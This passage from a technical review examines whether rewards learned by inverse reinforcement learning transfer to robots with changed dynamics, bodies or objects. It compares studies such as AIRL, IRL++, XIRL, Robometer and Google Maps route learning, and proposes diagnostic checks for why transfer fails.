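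The *oIRL* experiments reused each method's old policy without retraining. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) keeps adjusting the reward while the robot trains in the target environment. The table gives each score as a share of the score from training on the true reward. It uses the version of oIRL with four options and the version of AIRL that Gui and colleagues adapted for their tests.

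| Study | Target | What the robot used there | AIRL | Newer method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and colleagues | Ant, two legs disabled | Frozen reward | 41% | – |
| *oIRL* | Ant, one leg shortened | Old policy | 40% | 50% |
| *oIRL* | Ant, legs twice as long | Old policy | −8% | −1% |
| *oIRL* | Grid with a moved gap in a row of lava | Old policy | 64% | 81% |
| *oIRL* | Grid maze with a moved barrier | Old policy | 11% | 23% |
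| *oIRL* | Long-legged ant in a maze | Old policy | 29% | 57% |
| *oIRL* | Ant with a shortened leg in a maze | Old policy | 14% | 32% |
| *oIRL* | Long-legged ant pushing a block | Old policy | 2% | 61% |
| *oIRL* | Ant with a shortened leg pushing a block | Old policy | 20% | 48% |
| Gui and colleagues | Ant, new pairing of dynamics and goal | Reward still being learned | 82% | 93% |
| Gui and colleagues | Half-Cheetah, new pairing | Reward still being learned | 85% | 95% |
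| Gui and colleagues | Walker, new pairing | Reward still being learned | 86% | 96% |
| Gui and colleagues | Swimmer, new pairing | Reward still being learned | 84% | 97% |

Only the first row tests a frozen reward. AIRL's old policy reached 40% on the ant with one shortened leg, almost the same share as a policy retrained on its learned reward reached on the more badly damaged ant. Without the copying control, the two results would look equally good. The *oIRL* rows suggest that policies built from options handle changes better, but they don't test the rewards.

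### Shaping or the training algorithm

Zhang and colleagues compared training algorithms within AIRL. They learned a reward with either PPO, which is on-policy, or SAC, which is off-policy, in the source, then trained a new policy on it with either algorithm in the target. They tested five transfers:

- from a maze with its opening on the right to one with its opening on the left,
- from the same right-hand maze to a more complicated one, PointMaze-Multi,
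- from another maze, PointMaze-Double, to PointMaze-Multi,
- from a healthy ant to one with two disabled legs,
- from a healthy ant to one with legs twice as long.

Their controls were a random policy, behaviour cloning and SAC on the true reward, with five seeds for each method. They present the results as curves, without a table of scores. Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC came close to the true-reward curve in all five transfers. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Using PPO for both stages also beat the remaining methods in the right-to-left maze. The best combination, PPO followed by SAC, performed well with both 10,000 and a million expert samples. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the same comparison in nearly the same words, so it adds no independent evidence.

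Zhang and colleagues argue that off-policy algorithms add variance that spoils the recovered reward. In their account, an off-policy algorithm weights each old sample by the ratio of the current policy's probability for the action to the probability under the policy that collected it. Suppose the old policy took each of two actions half the time and the current one takes the first 90% of the time. The weights are then 1.8 and 0.2, which average 1 over the old samples but have a variance of 0.64. An on-policy algorithm always has a weight of 1, so the variance is zero.

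This explanation does not fit the algorithms they compared. The SAC update that Arnob gives contains no such ratio, while PPO does weight its samples by a ratio of this kind and limits how far that ratio can move from 1. PPO's advantage in the source environment may be real, but it needs another explanation.

Shaping could also explain why only one of the two rewards transferred in this experiment. Both algorithms had the same demonstrator and source maze, so the feasible set was the same and ambiguity alone can't explain the difference. But two algorithms can return differently shaped rewards from the same data.

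Restricting the reward to states should rule out most shaping in a maze where a point can move in any direction, but in practice the shaping may be barely detectable in the data. If one step covers 1% of the maze's width and an unwanted potential rises by 10 from one side to the other, moving left and moving right differ in potential by only 0.2. A learner whose action log-odds are off by 0.2 could miss a potential large enough to change the route in the target environment.

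The best evidence against shaping comes from the two transfers to PointMaze-Multi. Rewards learned with PPO in two different source mazes performed about equally well there. If the rewards had encoded their source mazes, one should have performed better than the other. This result supports the PPO rewards but does not explain why the SAC rewards failed.

Zhang and colleagues do not report training a new policy on the SAC rewards in the maze where those rewards were learned. Failure there would have ruled out the change of dynamics as the cause of failure in the target. They also ran the true-reward control only with SAC, so a poor result for PPO in the target might reflect PPO's own limits.

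The printed algorithm passes the target the reward log D − log(1 − D), which still contains the learned shaping term. In transition form, that term doesn't change which policy is best if the discount factor stays the same, but it can make that policy easier to find. This complicates the comparison because some of the good results may come from helpful shaping.

### Rewards that fail where they were learned

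In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ran the missing control by freezing rewards from a GAIL-style method and training new policies on them in the environments where they had learned the rewards. On Ant, the new policies got a negative score. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving well before they matched the expert.

Older IRL algorithms solve the whole planning problem for every candidate reward, so they have already trained a policy on each one. GAIL and AIRL save time by improving the policy only a little between changes to the reward. Their final policy has learned from a long series of rewards, and nobody has checked whether the last reward alone could train one.

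Sapora and colleagues made three main changes, in a method they call IRL++:

- The discriminator trains on the learner's entire history, so it continues to penalise mistakes that the learner no longer makes.
- Five discriminators train alongside five separate policies, and the reward is the discriminators' average.
- The learner's policy occasionally restarts from random parameters, less often as training goes on.

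With these changes, new policies trained from scratch did much better. An earlier section suggested that old data in SAC's replay buffer might distort AIRL's reward, which would explain Zhang and colleagues' failures. IRL++ deliberately gives its discriminator old data, so its better results make that explanation less likely. They don't rule it out, because IRL++'s discriminator does not use AIRL's formula.

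McKinney and colleagues found the same kind of failure with rewards learned from comparisons between clips of behaviour. They simulated the comparisons from a known reward on Half-Cheetah, kept the number of comparisons fixed, and varied how long the learner trained between collecting clips, up to a total of eight million steps. More training improved the original learner but made new policies worse. They suggest that the clips came to show mostly good behaviour, so the learned reward gave poor guidance to an untrained policy.

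A smaller test shows how this happens. An agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, so the data contained little about the outer one. A single neural network sometimes gave an outer square a higher reward than any square the agent had visited, and new policies went there. Some new policies did much better than the original learner, but almost as many did much worse. Averaging five networks reduced these falsely high rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original learner.

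*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained reward networks on the true reward, using transitions recorded from an expert. The labels were unambiguous, so any error came from limited coverage or from the network. Adding a second goal block to a small grid distorted the network's outputs, but a policy trained on them still performed well. The same network would have sent an agent towards an object that destroys the goal, giving a return of zero. A good score in one target environment is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is correct.

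These failures do not always appear immediately. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests flawed hand-written reward formulas after they have been corrected using human feedback. New policies trained well on the frozen rewards at first. With much longer training, results improved in a pandemic simulator but got worse in a glucose-control simulator. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used. This is practical, but it makes the reward safe only for a learner of limited skill.

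Some methods build retraining into the learning process. McKinney and colleagues report that new policies trained on f-IRL rewards reached expert level. Zhang and colleagues describe BC-IRL, which adjusts the reward so that the policy trained on it matches the demonstrations more closely.

Even a correct reward can be hard to learn from, so Sapora and colleagues add a shaping term to the frozen reward and optimize it by evolution. In each of 300 generations, they create 64 random variations of the potential that defines this term, train a policy with each, and shift the potential towards those that gave the fastest learning. This much training is practical in a simulator but would be wasteful on a real robot.

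An alternative is to use the expert's value function as the potential. This helped on Ant but hindered training on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues think the function's estimates are accurate only in states that the expert visits, while an agent early in training visits other states.

They then tested transfer in two ways. In the first, the target replaced 5% of the robot's actions with random ones. In the second, they changed the lengths of the robot's limbs and the ranges of its joints, drawing ten variants of each robot. Behaviour cloning got much worse in the second test, so that change was large enough to be informative. IRL++ beat cloning in both tests, and the evolved shaping term improved on IRL++ again. In the random-action test, it raised the final score as well as the speed of learning. Shaping doesn't alter which policies are optimal, so the unshaped reward must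 have been good enough to support the higher score, and the training algorithm had failed to find it. (Their shaping term has no discount factor, so this inference is exact only for undiscounted training.)

### New pairings of dynamics and goals

Gui and colleagues ask whether a robot can combine a body and a goal that it has seen only separately. For example, their source demonstrations show Half-Cheetah running in both directions, walking backward with only its front leg working, and walking forward with only its back leg or both legs working. The target is to walk forward with only the front leg working.

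ConTraIRL trains two neural networks, one for the dynamics and one for the goal, that each turn a state into a short list of numbers, or code. The dynamics network learns to give similar codes to experts with the same working legs, whatever their goal, while the goal network learns to give similar codes to experts with the same goal, whichever legs work. A state's reward is its similarity to the average code of experts with the same dynamics plus its similarity to the average code of experts with the same goal.

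Both comparisons use only experts at the same stage of the task. Hand-written rules divide each task into 20 stages, based on quantities such as joint positions, speed and elapsed time. The learner also gets "anchors", which are 20% of the states from one expert trajectory in the target environment.

The tests covered 12 new pairings for Ant, which had 44 for training, and three new pairings for each of the other robots. ConTraIRL reached 93% to 97% of the expert's score. PCIL, which does not separate dynamics from goals, reached 88% to 92% across the four robots and was the closest competitor on three of them. When only the dynamics changed, ConTraIRL and TraIRL, an earlier method with a single shared code, both reached 96% to 98%. On the new pairings, TraIRL fell to between 50% and 57%.

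Gui and colleagues attribute ConTraIRL's success to separating the two factors. When they replaced its two networks with one, the score on Ant fell from 93% to 27%. But the adapted AIRL also handles the factors jointly and scored 82%, so much of that drop must come from how ConTraIRL uses a single code.

Another test used simulated assistive robots that fed a person, gave them a drink or scratched an itch, with a pillar in one of ten positions. On new pairings of task and pillar position, ConTraIRL succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 31% for the best alternative.

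These results come from an easier problem than transferring a frozen reward. The learner practises in the target environment while the reward is still changing, and it needs substantial expert data from there. On Half-Cheetah, reducing the anchors from 20% to 10% of the trajectory cut the score from 95% to 53%. The score fell to 27% with 5% and to 4% with none. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without target data is outside the scope of their work.

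Their guarantee also concerns imitation. Under it, the robot will match the experts' average codes if some policy in the target can match both averages at every stage. If the new pairing calls for a way of moving that no source expert used, matching the experts' averages may not be the best behaviour.

### Telling the causes of failure apart

A low score in the target can have three causes:

- **An unidentified component.** The reward explains the demonstrations perfectly but contains a part, such as shaping, that matters under the new dynamics.
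- **Errors on unvisited states.** The reward is wrong in places that the data do not cover, and a new policy finds them.
- **Difficult optimisation.** The best policy for the learned reward is good, but the training algorithm doesn't find it.

The first two overlap where the source environment makes a state or transition impossible. They differ in whether more exploration in the source could correct the error. It could if the demonstrator and the learner were able to reach the state or make the transition but didn't, but if neither was able to, the error stays unidentified however much source data the learner collects.

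Without further training, researchers can check whether a transfer failed because of the learned reward or because of the training in the target environment. They usually have two policies for the target, one trained on the learned reward and one trained on the true reward, and they can score both by the learned reward. In the winter commute, suppose the robot courier keeps taking the flooded towpath. If its learned reward is the faulty one that gives 1 for setting out on the towpath, the towpath scores 3.57 and the road 0, so training worked and the reward is wrong. If the learned reward is correct but training stopped too early, the towpath scores −3.57 and the road −1.90. Training has then failed, because the robot missed a policy that scores higher under the learned reward. This second result doesn't prove that the reward is right, since a policy that scores even higher might be a bad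 one.

The other checks change one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows what to expect if only one cause is present.

| Check | Unidentified component | Errors on unvisited states | Difficult optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train a new policy in the unchanged source | Works | Often fails | Often fails |
| Score the true-reward policy by the learned reward | Scores no higher than the retrained policy | Scores no higher than the retrained policy | Scores higher |
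| Train for longer in the target | Stays bad or gets worse | Often gets worse | May improve |
| Add shaping in transition form | No lasting gain | No lasting gain | Can improve |
| Collect more varied data in the source | No gain | Improves | Little effect |
| Add demonstrations from different dynamics | Can improve | Improves if they cover the missing states | Little effect |

Researchers can isolate the causes of poor transfer more easily in small environments. Knowing every transition and computing the best policy exactly rules out poor optimisation, and data that cover every state and action rule out gaps in coverage. Fu and colleagues' random 16-state environments come close to meeting these conditions, so they provide better evidence that unidentified shaping harms transfer than any result on the ant.

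Sapora and colleagues come closest to a full diagnosis for simulated robots, because they retrained in both the source and the target and tested the effect of shaping. Changed dynamics cannot explain the failures in the source, and the gains from shaping suggest that optimisation was difficult. All three causes remain possible for the SAC rewards that failed in Zhang and colleagues' mazes. Retraining in the source maze and using the learned reward to score the policy trained on the true reward would narrow them down.

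## Transfer tests on robots, vehicles and road networks

In a simulator, a researcher can weaken one joint without changing anything else. Tests with physical robots, human videos and road networks usually change the robot's whole body, the scene or the goal. Of these changes, only a new body is certain to change the dynamics, and it also changes many other things.

### Learning from other bodies

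A human hand and a two-fingered gripper have no actions in common, so a reward learned from one and used to train the other can't depend on actions. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, made the reward depend only on camera images. Their method trains a neural network to turn each video frame into a short list of numbers. It takes a frame from one video, finds the closest match in a second video of the same task, often by a different body, and then looks for the closest match to that frame back in the first video. Training shrinks the gap between where this round trip starts and where it ends, so frames from the same stage of the task get similar numbers. The reward is

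r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where φ(s) is the network's output for the current image, g is its average output for the last frames of all the videos, and κ is a scaling constant.

The main test used a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a zone. Three agents were sticks of different lengths, and the fourth was a gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can push all the debris at once and needed 48 steps on average, while the gripper needed 111. For each agent, Zakka and colleagues learned a reward from about 1,000 successful demonstrations by each of the other three, then trained a new policy on it. They also tested rewards learned from data that included demonstrations by an agent with the same body. In both cases, agents learned at least as fast as on the true reward, which was the fraction of debris in the zone. The true reward stays at zero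 until the first piece arrives, whereas the learned reward rises as the agent makes progress. Training on the true reward therefore doesn't set an upper limit on performance here, and the comparison doesn't measure regret.

In a second test, Zakka and colleagues trained a simulated Sawyer robot arm to push a puck, using a reward learned from videos of people. The arm learned faster with this reward than with the simulator's own. They had not yet trained a policy on a physical robot.

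The method avoids much of the usual ambiguity by assuming that every demonstration succeeds and that the last frame shows success. If the reward is highest only at the goal, an agent that can reach the goal and stay there will do so under any dynamics, provided it discounts future rewards little enough, but it may take a poor route. Suppose the starting state has a reward of −1, and an intermediate state has a reward of −0.2 because the demonstrators could always finish from it in one step. An agent with a new body can reach the intermediate state in one step but needs three more to finish from there. It could instead go directly from the start to the goal in two steps, each with a reward of −1 because both states look like the start. Ignoring discounting, the direct route totals −2 and the detour totals −1 − 3 × 0.2 = −1.6, so the agent takes four steps instead of two.

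Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, did not assume that every demonstration succeeds. They held out the medium stick and learned from 200 trajectories by each of the other agents, in which the agents swept from none to all three pieces into the zone. An agent trained on the XIRL reward could no longer get any piece near the zone, although Mattson and colleagues had computed the goal from known successes. They suggest that the method matched the last frames of failures with the last frames of successes, which made failures look like completed tasks.

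Two methods that used simulated human feedback did much better than XIRL on the mixed data, but neither did as well as XIRL trained only on successes. One learned a reward from 5,000 comparisons between trajectories. The other sorted 600 trajectories into 18 groups by quality and matched frames only within each group.

Mattson and colleagues also checked how well each reward ranked 400 new trajectories of the medium stick, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The XIRL reward that failed in training scored 0.61, while the reward from sorted groups, which trained a much better policy, scored 0.52. Ranking recorded behaviour correctly is therefore weak evidence that a reward can train a policy for a new body.

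In *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) learned rewards from videos of people reaching, pushing and putting a peg in a box. They replaced raw images with the positions of objects and the distances between them, which removes differences in appearance. They then trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical xArm robot. On the real pushing task, the policy trained on the learned reward beat one trained on a hand-designed reward. But the robot only ran finished policies, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a policy were trained on the learned reward under the arm's real dynamics.

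### Reward models for many robots

*RoboReward* (2026) notes that earlier learned rewards typically served a single robot setup, and tests 22 vision-language models as rewards for many robots. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one such model on more than a million trajectories from 21 robot bodies, along with human videos. The model receives a video and a written instruction and estimates progress from 0 to 1. For expert demonstrations, the training target is the fraction of the video that has elapsed. Failed attempts have no such label, so the model also learns to predict which of two videos shows the task done better.

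Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new videos of six bodies, three of which were absent from its training data. In successful videos, its progress estimates correlated with elapsed time at 0.94. Its ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the correct order. The best RoboReward models reached 0.88 and 0.50 on these measures.

The first measure is too easy. A version of Robometer trained only on progress labels scored 0.93 on it but 0.31 on the ranking test. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) explains that steadily successful demonstrations can't show whether a model recognises progress or just elapsed time. The versions of Robometer that ranked attempts better also trained policies faster on two simulated tasks, in contrast to Mattson and colleagues' result.

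Other recent tests on physical systems stop before policy training. *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (2026) reports an accuracy score of 72.3 for progress estimates in an unfamiliar humanoid setting, compared with 56.5 for a general-purpose model. *GenFlowRL* (2025) derives a reward from how objects move in videos of human hands. The reward rose as expected while a real arm made fixed movements that followed the human ones, but the arm did not learn from the reward. *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer* (2025) turns human motion into a generated video of the robot and then into robot actions, without using a reward.

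Liang and colleagues trained policies for a new physical robot, the SO-101 arm, using recordings of expert and poor attempts by the arm at two tasks. Robometer scored the recordings without further training. On average, the policies succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative, which was either RoboReward or a reward for success alone.

This is useful evidence of transfer to a new body, but the conditions were favourable. The policies learned from fixed recordings, so they could not explore and find states that the model scores too highly. The recordings also included expert behaviour by the target arm. Liang and colleagues did not compare Robometer with a reward learned from those expert recordings, so the result doesn't show how much the change of body reduced performance.

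The Robometer paper also used its reward for live practice on a Franka arm, where it raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward, the policy reached 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave full reward for picking up the wrong object. However, the paper does not list the Franka among the robots missing from Robometer's training data.

### Route choice in Google Maps

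*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) learns route preferences from 110 million recorded trips on a road network with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto another segment. The reward for a turn depends on features such as predicted travel time, distance, road type and surface. A route planner then finds the highest-reward path to any destination, including those absent from the recorded trips.

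A road network is an easier case than a robot because a given turn always leads to the same place. Every action has one outcome, so S'-redistribution has no effect. Shaping is harmless too. Without discounting, its terms cancel along a route except for

Φ(destination) − Φ(origin)

which is the same for every route between two points. A new destination or a road closure doesn't change that. A constant added to every turn would matter, as in other tasks that end, but the recorded choices between routes with more and fewer turns reveal it.

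A new road can break this protection. If shaping adds 3 to the score of every existing route from one junction to another, but the planner scores a new road between them without shaping, the new road's score will be 3 too low relative to the existing routes.

The engineers also narrowed the choice of reward by starting from hand-tuned costs, which combine travel time with penalties for features like U-turns and unpaved roads. They required every reward to be zero or negative. One version adds a separate parameter for each connection in the road network, with a penalty that keeps most of these parameters at zero.

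Worldwide, the learned reward reproduced 49.6% of drivers' routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned costs. In tests across nine cities, the hand-tuned costs matched 42.7% of driving routes. A neural network that used only road features matched 46.3%, and adding separate parameters for particular connections raised this to 50.3%. More than half of the improvement over the hand-tuned costs came from these added parameters. One of them corrected an error in Nottingham, where the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Such corrections are useful locally but can't transfer to another city.

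Accuracy fell when the researchers applied a reward learned in one region to another. They attribute the drop to local preferences, but it could also mean that the same feature stands for different things in different places. For instance, drivers might avoid unpaved roads in one city because of potholes, while unpaved roads in another city are smooth. No true reward is available to determine which explanation is right. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the routes drivers took, and a different route could be just as good.

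### New objects for the same robot

Learned rewards can also fail when the dynamics stay the same but the robot meets unfamiliar objects. Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to pack for an art class by demonstrating with a paintbrush. The demonstrations don't show whether the arm should also pack modelling clay. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model to fill this gap:

1. The language model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary movements, such as the shortest path, and infers an intent, for example "pack art supplies". The person does not have to state it.
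2. For each new object, it decides whether the object plays the same role under that intent as one from training. If so, the robot treats the clay as a paintbrush. Otherwise it treats the object as irrelevant.
3. The robot scores possible movements with its original reward, a weighted sum of hand-chosen features such as the gripper's distance from objects.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. They used a known reward to generate pairs of preferred and non-preferred movements, then measured how often each method identified the preferred one. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on two packing and storage tasks and by 7% on two simpler tasks. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by name, or with a language model that was not given an inferred intent. Matching by name tends to confuse a paintbrush with a toothbrush, while matching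 by appearance tends to confuse it with a broomstick. On a physical Franka arm, GIFT favoured packing clay and storing an iPhone when it chose among four movements, each with a different unseen object.

GIFT doesn't address changed dynamics. It replaces the identities of objects, leaves quantities such as the arm's position unchanged, and applies the old reward. If the gripper became slippery, GIFT would give the same movement the same score, including any reward shaping that had become harmful. It uses a language model to resolve a different ambiguity, namely whether the person wanted to pack paintbrushes, art supplies or wooden objects. This inference relies on the language model's general knowledge, and Amin and colleagues warn that the inferred intent may be too broad or too narrow. The method also needs the objects to be described in words.

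### Which tests changed the dynamics

The table covers the studies that used a learned reward to train a policy, plan a route or rank movements.

| Study | What changed | What the reward depends on | Do actions enter? | True reward available? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zakka and colleagues | Body | Images | No | Yes, in simulation |
| Mattson and colleagues | Body | Images | No | Yes, in simulation |
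| Kumar and colleagues | Body and appearance | Object positions | No | Yes, in simulation |
| Liang and colleagues | Body, scene and task | Video and an instruction | No | Only success or failure on physical robots |
| *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* | Destination or region | Road features and separate parameters for connections | Yes, as turns | No |
| Amin and colleagues | Objects and layout | Hand-chosen features | No | Yes, in simulation |

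Four of the six studies change the body and therefore the dynamics. Three of these trained their policies entirely in simulation, and only Liang and colleagues trained on data from a new physical robot. None of the six studies reports regret relative to the best possible policy in the target environment.

Even the four studies that change the body don't isolate the effect of dynamics, because a new body also looks different on camera. Neither Zakka and colleagues nor Mattson and colleagues list the copying control among their comparisons. The three sticks have the same controls, so running one stick's policy on another would have shown how much the change of body mattered.

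Physical tests are also small. Liang and colleagues evaluated each policy over 20 attempts, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%. A cleaner test would keep the same arm, camera and objects but change the friction or the load, then compare a policy retrained on the frozen reward with the old policy.
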